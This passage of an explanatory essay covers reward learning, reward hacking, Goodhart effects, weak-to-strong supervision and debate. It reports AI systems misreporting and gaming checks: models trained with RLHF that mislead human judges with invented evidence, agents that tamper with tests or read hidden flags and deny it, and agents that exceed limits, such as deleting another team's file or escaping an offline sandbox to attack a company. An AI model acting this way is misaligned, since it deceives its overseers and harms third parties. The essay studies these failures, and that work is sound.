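The data limit the possible gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. On average, at most 2pM of these are relevant to the new prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one has an expected gain of zero. The policy can't do better than to pick the best of the relevant answers that people have compared, or an uncompared answer if those are all below average.

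Let Z be the gain from that ideal choice. The value of exp(tZ) can't exceed 1 plus the sum of exp(t × gain) over all the relevant compared answers. Each term in the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) × exp(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average Z ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2.

This has the same form as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its smallest value is σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

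The limit rises very slowly with more data. If p = 1 and the KL budget isn't the constraint, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow 5.4. Aouad and colleagues also show that a well-designed dataset can come within a constant factor of the limit. With a million comparisons, for example, people could compare every pair among 1,414 answers to rank them all. The theorem suggests increasing the KL budget roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For a million comparisons and p = 1, the limits from the data and the KL budget are equal at 14.5 nats, and a larger budget doesn't raise the maximum gain.

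### What the experiments support

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of that model's comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of candidates at which best-of-n selection gave the highest gold reward.

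A curve based on √(ln M), with two fitted constants, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and 95% to 96% when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Curves based on M or √M fitted much worse, so the results clearly show diminishing returns. They are weaker evidence for the exact formula, because a curve based on ln M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy with clean labels, compared with 99.2% for √(ln M), and fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy.

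The experiment also violates the theorem's main assumption, that the rewards of different answers are independent. The test prompts did not appear in the training data, so none of the compared answers was a candidate answer to any of them. Taken literally, the theorem would then rule out any gain. The reward models did improve the answers, so they must have learned something general from the comparisons, such as that good code handles empty inputs. Aouad and colleagues describe p as a stylised measure of how well the data carry over to other prompts, but their proof does not explain how this happens.

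Such generalisation can remove the theorem's data limit. Suppose quality were a weighted sum of ten features that the judge could measure. A few thousand comparisons might give accurate estimates of the ten weights, and the judge could then rank any number of answers that nobody had compared. How far optimisation could go would depend on how well the estimated weights predicted quality for answers unlike those in the data.

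A known reward is the extreme case, because the rule scores every new answer correctly without any comparisons. With no data limit, only σ√(2K) remains in this model, and it keeps growing as the policy moves. AlphaGo Zero could therefore move far from human play without its scoring becoming less accurate.

### Can an imperfect reward be safe to optimise?

Perhaps developers could find a reward that leaves out some details but never favours a worse policy over a better one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

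"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the proxy gives a point only for the attic, the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. But if the proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, no fixed choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner.

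This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner. Cleaning only the attic, with probability one half, earns 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, on average. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but makes the owner worse off.

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching to a policy that scores higher on it never lowers the true reward. They prove that when the policy can be any set of probabilities, as it can in a language model, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy. If there are finitely many policies to choose from, useful unhackable proxies exist.

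The definition is very strict because it counts a proxy as hackable even if training would never make the harmful switch. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it too restrictive and argues that a useful definition should separate reasonable proxies from ones unrelated to the goal and specify how low the true reward must fall before it counts as hacking. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Their theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every amount and method of optimisation, so developers have to limit the optimisation or the available policies.

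### When to stop

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised proxy rewards in small simulated tasks, such as finding a way across a grid. They generated both the true and proxy rewards at random. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The average reward is a weighted sum of these coordinates, so each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction initially improves both. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of the set of possible points and has to turn and follow that edge.

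Suppose an assistant's replies have limited room for useful content, c, and flattery, f, so that c + f can't exceed 1. The true reward is c − 0.5f and the proxy is c + 1.2f, so the directions in which they increase fastest are about 77 degrees apart. If a reply starts with neither content nor flattery, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to add both, in a ratio of 1 to 1.2. The reply is full when c is 0.45 and f is 0.55, and by then the true reward has risen from 0 to 0.18. After that, the proxy can rise only if flattery replaces content. Replacing all the content raises the proxy only from 1.11 to 1.20, while the true reward falls to −0.5.

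In this example, the proxy rises quickly until the reply is full and then very slowly. Karwowski and colleagues turn this change into a stopping rule. If the angle between the two directions is known to be at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. Here the maximum rate is 1.56 and sin θ is 0.97, so the threshold is about 1.5. Along the edge the rate is 0.14, so the rule stops training as soon as the reply is full, which is when the true reward is highest.

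The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it stops optimisation as soon as any true reward consistent with θ might start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. On average, this lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the task. The rule also requires a reliable upper bound on θ. Chatbot developers would have to estimate that bound from expert judgements or from how they trained the reward model, and the guarantee fails if they set it too low.

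### Could the failure be catastrophic?

The bad outcomes in the examples so far are bad answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what could happen if a very capable system acted in the world to maximise a fixed proxy for what people want.

Marklund and colleagues compare two robots that know nothing about people's preferences. An untrained robot that moves at random will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the world into something no one wants. The researchers call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between these two cases.

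Their main theorem gives a minimum amount of information about people's preferences that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. It has four important assumptions:

- The values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution.
- These values are also independent of which outcomes the system can bring about.
- The designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment.
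- The system then finds the policy that is best for the proxy.

The minimum is roughly the information needed to identify an acceptable outcome, divided by the chance that the system could bring about a given outcome if it tried. The division is needed because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to be right about enough outcomes that at least one is likely to be achievable.

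For example, suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, and maximising a random reward produces a value close to zero (0.001 in the theorem's formula). The first quantity is then about 4 bits. If the best chance of achieving any particular outcome is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits. Each comparison provides at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 billion comparisons.

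This argument depends heavily on the independence of outcomes, as did Aouad and colleagues' theorem. Go clearly violates that assumption, because a page of rules determines the value of every finished board. Human preferences also have some structure. People who object to one world without breathable air would object to nearly all of them, so a single judgement can rule out a vast number of outcomes.

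Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the required information would still be enormous. They assume that the outcomes in a group are either all possible or all impossible. If a group contains many different outcomes and the system can usually achieve at least one of them, far less information is needed. The danger therefore depends largely on how well a reward model generalises to situations that no one has judged, which the theorem can't establish.

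Marklund and colleagues also prove that weaker optimisation can be useful. No matter how little information people provide, some proxy improves on the harmless starting point if a strong enough KL penalty keeps the system near that point. This matches the early rise in the three-answer example. They suggest that updating the proxy while the system acts could also help, because people could then respond to outcomes they hadn't foreseen.

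The theorem describes a system that keeps maximising its proxy after deployment. A deployed language model usually has frozen parameters, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions such models are safe, since a model might still behave as if it were pursuing a reward.

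## Can a learned reward teach a model more than its human judges know?

A reward model that predicted its raters' judgements perfectly would also repeat their mistakes. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that relying on human judgement usually creates "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the system can't discover better strategies that its raters don't appreciate. Silver helped develop AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

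The claim fits the earlier Go example, in which most raters prefer the position after move A, so training makes the better move B rarer. But researchers have also used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, which they could not easily have demonstrated themselves. Whether a model can learn more than its raters know depends largely on what they can see when they judge.

### Judging in advance or measuring the result

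Silver and Sutton call it *prejudgement* when an expert judges an action without seeing what it leads to. A doctor who rates a health assistant's advice is prejudging it. A *grounded reward* instead measures what happens afterwards, such as changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Exam results could serve as the reward for a language tutor, and measurements of strength could serve as the reward for a system that designs new materials.

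A person can still provide a grounded reward. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty does so, but an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that it will be tasty does not. If an odd ingredient works better than the expert expects, the system will learn to use it only from the eater's report.

No single measurement covers everything a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The network would adjust the combination according to the user's satisfaction, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning from measurements.

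A grounded reward can still be a poor proxy. For example, a drug might lower someone's resting heart rate without making them fitter. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes "likes", and OpenAI thinks a reward based on thumbs-up clicks probably contributed to the flattery in its GPT-4o update. Silver and Sutton accept that their approach can't guarantee perfect alignment, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that it leaves the main alignment problem unsolved.

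Measurements can also be slow. A person can compare hundreds of short video clips in an hour, but trying 900 month-long fitness programmes one after another would take 75 years. Many users could try programmes at the same time, but each result would still take a month.

### Recognising a backflip

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* describes how researchers taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. They compared 900 pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, in less than an hour. Those comparisons provided at most 900 bits of feedback, about as much information as 110 characters of plain text.

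A person would struggle to demonstrate a backflip by controlling the robot's joints, and it isn't obvious how to write a formula that rewards one. But the researchers could easily tell which of two clips looked more like a backflip. The training algorithm found the right commands by trial and error. With 800 comparisons, the researchers also taught another robot to run on one leg.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared learned rewards with known ones by hiding the true reward from the agent in eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. On the robot tasks, a reward learned from 700 human comparisons between clips of the agent's behavior led to nearly the same performance as the true reward. A reward learned from 1,400 comparisons by a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward led to slightly better performance than the true reward.

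A learned reward can work better than the true reward because it gives useful feedback earlier. In the driving game Enduro, a beginner rarely passes another car by chance and so rarely scores. Human raters favoured any progress towards passing, and the program trained on their judgements beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the researchers told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Training on the raters' choices worked better than training on comparisons based on the true reward, even though that reward also included a bonus for staying upright.

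In Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders, programs trained on comparisons improved a lot but didn't match those trained on the true score.

The raters in these experiments watched what the robot or game character did, so they were closer to judging the results of its actions than to predicting them. The backflip shows that human judgement can train a system to do what people can't, but it doesn't refute Silver and Sutton's argument about actions whose consequences raters can't see.

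### Going beyond the best demonstration

People can also rank attempts that are all poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, used such rankings to train programs that often did better than every attempt in the data. Their method, T-REX, starts with recordings of the attempts, ranked from worst to best. A reward model scores each moment of a recording, and training adjusts the scores so that clips from better recordings have higher totals. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to maximize those scores.

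Suppose the recordings show a robot running one, two and three metres. A policy that imitates them will run about three metres at best. But a reward of one point per metre fits the ranking of these recordings and keeps rising after three metres, so reinforcement learning can search for a policy that runs ten.

For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues recorded a partly trained program playing each game 12 times, which gives 66 pairs of recordings to compare. They trained T-REX with the correct ranking and, separately, with the majority choices of paid online workers. The scores below come from the best of three training runs.

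| Game | Best recording | T-REX, correct ranking | T-REX, human choices | Accuracy of human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

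T-REX beat the best recording in seven of the eight games with the correct ranking and in five with human choices. The margins are large partly because the recordings were weak. The expert game tester in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari study outscored T-REX (with the correct ranking) in six of the seven games in both studies. The exception was Breakout, where the expert's best score was 79.

Brown and colleagues also used recordings of novice human players in five games. T-REX scored 6,869 in Qbert, where the best novice scored 875, and it also clearly beat the best novice in Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It did worse than the best novice in Ms Pacman and scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Both games, like Hero, involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims.

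More than one reward can fit the same ranking. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won, presumably because the better recordings also lasted longer. To test whether the learned rewards were accurate outside the data, the researchers compared predicted and true scores on play much better than the recordings. The scores agreed well in five games.

T-REX had its largest margin in Qbert, but this success was partly luck, because the reward model had not correctly learned what good play looks like. The policy found that it could repeatedly score points by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which never happened in the recordings.

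### Why training a judge first can help

Developers can train a policy directly on people's comparisons of answers, or first train a reward model on them and use it to score new answers. The extra step seems unnecessary, because the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that the comparisons don't. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy, provided that the policy and the reward model can represent equivalent sets of functions.

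Training through a reward model helps in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise text with and without this step, using direct preference optimisation (DPO) in both cases so that the algorithm would not affect the comparison. With the step, the policy generated 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new training pair. This raised the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by about 10 to 12 percentage points. The gain was similar when they used only a fraction of the human comparisons.

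A learned reward may help because judging behavior can be simpler than producing it. In a maze, a few comparisons between routes may be enough to show that people want to reach the exit without going through walls. Learning the policy directly would require data on the best direction in every part of the maze. With a reward based on the simple rule, reinforcement learning can find those directions without that data.

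If this explanation is right, the advantage of learning a reward first should disappear when judging an output is as hard as producing it. The researchers tested this first by asking for summaries of only two words, and learning a reward first improved the win rate by about one percentage point at most. They then scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a particular human-written summary. A model has to know the human summary to judge by that standard, and if it knows the summary, it can write it out. Learning a reward first gave no advantage in this test.

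Swamy and colleagues also examined several other explanations, such as the reward model's ability to learn from more varied data, and found evidence that none of them fully explains the advantage. They say only that their own explanation has the least evidence against it. Their explanation also predicts that the advantage would vanish with unlimited comparisons, because the data would then show directly what to do in every situation.

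Go is an extreme example of the same gap. Its rules fit on a page, but AlphaGo Zero needed millions of games to work out how to win under them. Similarly, people's comparisons can provide a rule for a learned reward, and training can then find actions that satisfy it, including some that none of the raters had thought of. If the comparisons produce the wrong rule, training will find actions that satisfy that rule instead.

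### Can a strong model learn from a weak teacher?

The people who judged the backflips could recognise a backflip. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) instead studied teachers that often give wrong answers. They used a small language model to represent people and a large one to represent a future system that people can't reliably judge. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels.

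Their main measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of the large model when trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. The researchers then added a term to the loss that encouraged the student to be confident in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

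On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest teachers, but could recover more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. Working up through models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next, also helped. Results were worst for reward modelling, the task most relevant to RLHF. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

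A student can outperform its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are hard to learn. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are random, most labels are correct for every kind of review, and the student will do best by learning the real difference. But if the teacher gets all the sarcastic reviews wrong and the rest right, the student can learn to make the same mistake.

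Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors. But students much larger than their teachers often improved at first and then got worse within one pass through the training data. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The teacher has to be accurate on new examples, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and the student shouldn't train on its labels for too long.

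*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a common explanation that weak labels draw out knowledge the student already has from pretraining and don't give it new abilities. If this is right, the experiments are less reassuring about people supervising more capable models, because the large models in them had read a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well. Knowledge that no person has may be harder to draw out. A future system may also be better at imitating human mistakes than a large model is at imitating a small model's mistakes.

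A student may also do well on data like its training set but fail on other data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) examines this problem in reward models trained on a weaker model's preferences.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on reasoning problems in three settings: with few problems, with errors in the reward, and with proxy rewards that needed no outside labels. Some models quickly reached a high training reward but had only memorised. In others the reward rose slowly, and performance on new problems rose with it. Which of these happened could be predicted from how well a model's written steps supported its final answers before reinforcement learning began, but not from the variety of its answers. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning, together with further pretraining on relevant text, allowed a small Llama model to generalise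 in all three settings after it had failed in each.

In 2026 AI agents made rapid progress on Burns and colleagues' problem. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000.

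The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that nine agents each had access to a server that evaluated their attempts. Measuring the recovered gap requires correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human judgement. The agents also hacked the reward in ways that Anthropic had not anticipated, and the results "vanished in production", according to The Decoder's headline. The experiment shows that agents can search for training methods very effectively when they have a good score to aim at, but it is weaker evidence that a method found this way would work without such a score.

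### Critiques and debate

Another approach is to make the judge better. An AI critic can point out possible flaws in an answer, so the judge only has to check whether each one is real. Earlier studies found that such critiques helped people notice errors in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved a programming or logic problem and argued for its solution. In one condition, called *consultancy*, the judge heard only that argument. In the other, a second copy of the stronger model also examined the solution and told the judge whether it agreed. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct, and the researchers checked its verdicts using tests or known answers.

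They scored the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying wrong ones.

| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solved alone | Gain from the critic (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% (code) | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% (code) | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% (code) | +1.4 |
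| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% (logic) | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% (logic) | +15.7 |

The critic helped in three of the five pairs, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for bad reasoning.

In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions much less often after seeing a critique, and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. They found that further rounds of argument added little to the benefit of a single critique.

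In debate, two models usually defend opposite answers. When the debaters can quote a text that the judge can't see, debate tends to work better than consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge. One reason, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), is that a lone adviser defending a wrong answer can hide the relevant evidence. Results have been weaker when the judge can see everything, because the debaters have no hidden evidence to reveal.

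In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people with mistaken beliefs. They chose ten little-known topics in science and technology, picked ten aspects of each, and wrote a true and a false statement about every aspect. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic in general. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn.

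The debate raised the rate at which human judges chose the true statement from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Hearing a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

AI judges didn't benefit as consistently. When the researchers gave them no initial false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In panels of similar judges who discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer switched to the wrong one more often than a minority with the wrong answer switched to the right one. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

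Debate can also supply the reward during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one player writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and an AI judge gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues describe this work as the first evidence that training with debate leads to less reward hacking than ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

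### Smaller questions and written criteria

A judge can also divide a question that is too hard into easier ones. *Iterated amplification* combines the answers to these subquestions and uses the result as a training signal. For instance, to decide whether a long contract is safe to sign, a team might have a model examine each clause and then look for conflicts between clauses.

Breaking a question into smaller ones works only if the parts can be answered separately, and small errors can add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 answers and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, all of them will be right only about 37% of the time. A judge who can check the final conclusion in some other way may catch the mistakes, but the method is most needed when the judge has no other way to check.

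Experts can also write the rubrics that AI judges use. Doctors might require an answer about chest pain to recommend urgent care and to ask about current medicines. A model that couldn't have written those criteria may still be able to tell whether an answer meets them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such reusable evaluators can apply human standards to many outputs without a new human judgement for every task.

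A rubric lets a few experts influence far more answers than they could read. But it is prejudgement, in Silver and Sutton's sense, because the experts choose the criteria before anyone sees the results of acting on the answers. If a model proposed a better treatment than any considered by the doctors who wrote the rubric, it would get no credit for the treatment and might lose points for leaving out the usual one. The doctors would need evidence from patients to correct the rubric.

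### What people can do and what they can recognise

Someone who can't play the violin can usually tell a beginner from a professional. A program trained on that person's choices between performances could become a much better violinist than the listener. Eventually, though, its performances would all be so good that the listener couldn't tell which had the better technique. Further training might then favour whichever performance was louder or more dramatic.

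A learned reward can keep improving a policy only while the judges rank the policy's current answers correctly more often than not. Suppose judges compare two answers, and the one they choose gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. If they pick the better answer 90% of the time, it earns 0.8 more than the worse one on average. At 55%, the difference is 0.1, and detecting it equally reliably takes more than 100 times as many comparisons. At 50%, the policy learns nothing about quality, and below that it gets worse.

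The answers a reward model must judge change as the policy improves, so accuracy on old data isn't enough. T-REX's reward model for the Atari game Hero learned from a correct ranking of the recordings, but the policy trained on it scored zero. The policy may also learn to mislead its raters, making the rankings that training depends on less accurate.

A model can learn to do things people cannot do if its raters can recognise a good result, as they could with the backflip. Exceeding what people can recognise is much harder. A rater who read a proof thousands of pages long could not reliably distinguish it from a version with one false step, though a proof checker could. Similarly, a rater judging Move 37 when AlphaGo played it might well have marked it down, because a human expert would almost never have chosen it.

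Critiques and debates can help judges recognise flaws they would otherwise miss, if someone in the process can find the flaws and the judges can check them. Results can also change what experts recognise as good, as TD-Gammon's play did in backgammon. Comparisons collected from leading players after that change could have taught a new program moves that the same players would once have rejected.

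## When reward and intention differ, what does training make a model good at?

AlphaGo Zero became better than any human at winning Go because its reward was winning. If the reward comes from a grader, such as a rater, a reward model or a set of tests, the same process can make a model better than any human at satisfying that grader. Often the best way to satisfy a grader is to do the task well. When cheating satisfies the grader better, training favours cheating instead, and the model can become better at it than any human.

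The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a version of AlphaZero that trains only in games against hired human players. Suppose the players hope for close, interesting games but tend to blunder when they are short of time. Because the program is rewarded for winning, it would learn to complicate the position whenever their clocks ran low. After millions of games, it might predict their mistakes better than any coach could, but it would still not be rewarded for giving them the games they enjoy.

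Language models get a similar amount of practice at satisfying their graders. DeepSeek-R1-Zero received scores for about 5.3 million answers during training. A student answering 100 exam questions a day would need 145 years to get as much feedback on what examiners accept.

### When does cheating pay?

Suppose a coding model passes the tests on 25% of its attempts when it works honestly and on 90% when it tampers with the tests. At first it tampers in 1% of its attempts. With the simple policy gradient and step size from the earlier two-move Go example, it tampers in 50% of attempts after about 210 updates and in 90% about 25 updates later. The calculation is the same as for a good Go move that experts rarely play, because tampering earns a higher average reward.

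If the grader catches some of the tampering and gives it a reward of zero, tampering stops getting more reward on average than honest attempts when 90% × (1 − share caught) equals the success rate of honest attempts.

| Honest attempts that pass | Share of tampering the grader must catch |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 25% | 72% |
| 1% | 99% |

Cheating increases a model's reward most on problems it can rarely solve honestly. Developers can't just avoid hard problems, because a model learns little from problems it always solves.

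Real training involves many such pressures at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces *trait selection decomposition*, a quantitative framework for describing why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures directly.

### Convincing people who judge in a hurry

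With a human grader, the equivalent of tampering is an answer that is wrong but convincing. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this in reading-comprehension questions about long passages and in programming problems. They took answers from the same model before and after RLHF, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, and compared these judgments with the known answers.

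RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading comprehension and by 18.3 points for programming. On the reading questions, the trained model cherry-picked or invented evidence for its answers. Its programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed the evaluators' own tests.

Suppose half of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 40% of the wrong ones. If training raises that rate to 64% but the model doesn't solve any more problems, people approve 12 more answers in every 100, and a developer who tracked only approval would see this as progress.

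Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later reviewed the code and reported bugs that made the training set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The size of the increase may therefore not carry over to ordinary RLHF. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggests that the underlying pressure is real, but flattering a user is easier than constructing a false argument that survives ten minutes of checking.

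### How often do agents cheat on checkable tasks?

Reward hacking is easier to count when a program does the checking. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent is counted as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using.

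| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can separate the best models from the worst but can't rank the best ones.

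Cheating is more common in tests of hacking skills, where an agent has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 such tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the flag from the evaluation's own files. Without the cheated attempts, the average success rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1%. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found far less cheating, including one by NIST, the US standards agency, that found it in only 0.3% of logs.

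Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK government's AI Security Institute tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. The institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. It uses another language model to check the record of each attempt for cheating, and treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases.

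These rates aren't directly comparable. An agent that has to break into a system has more opportunities to break the rules than one that tidies a shared cache, and an instruction to find a flag may not make clear which routes are legitimate. But cheating on a test can have consequences outside it. Faisal describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

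### What reduces cheating?

Kouremetis tested the simplest remedy, telling the model not to cheat. With the stricter of two warnings, which listed the prohibited behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cheating fell to 8.5% of attempts, from 33.0% with the ordinary prompt. Eight models still sometimes succeeded by cheating, and warnings made cheating more common in four models. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

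Rejecting a cheat seems to help less when other agents can see the cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Agents were given a shared record of their teammates' submissions and told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty record, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% when the record contained an accepted cheat. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

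The effect also carried over to new problems. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, and 2% of the others did. Nobody retrained the models during these experiments, so the agents were responding to what they read. An agent could take an accepted cheat as evidence about what the organisers allow, though that doesn't explain why so many copied the rejected ones.

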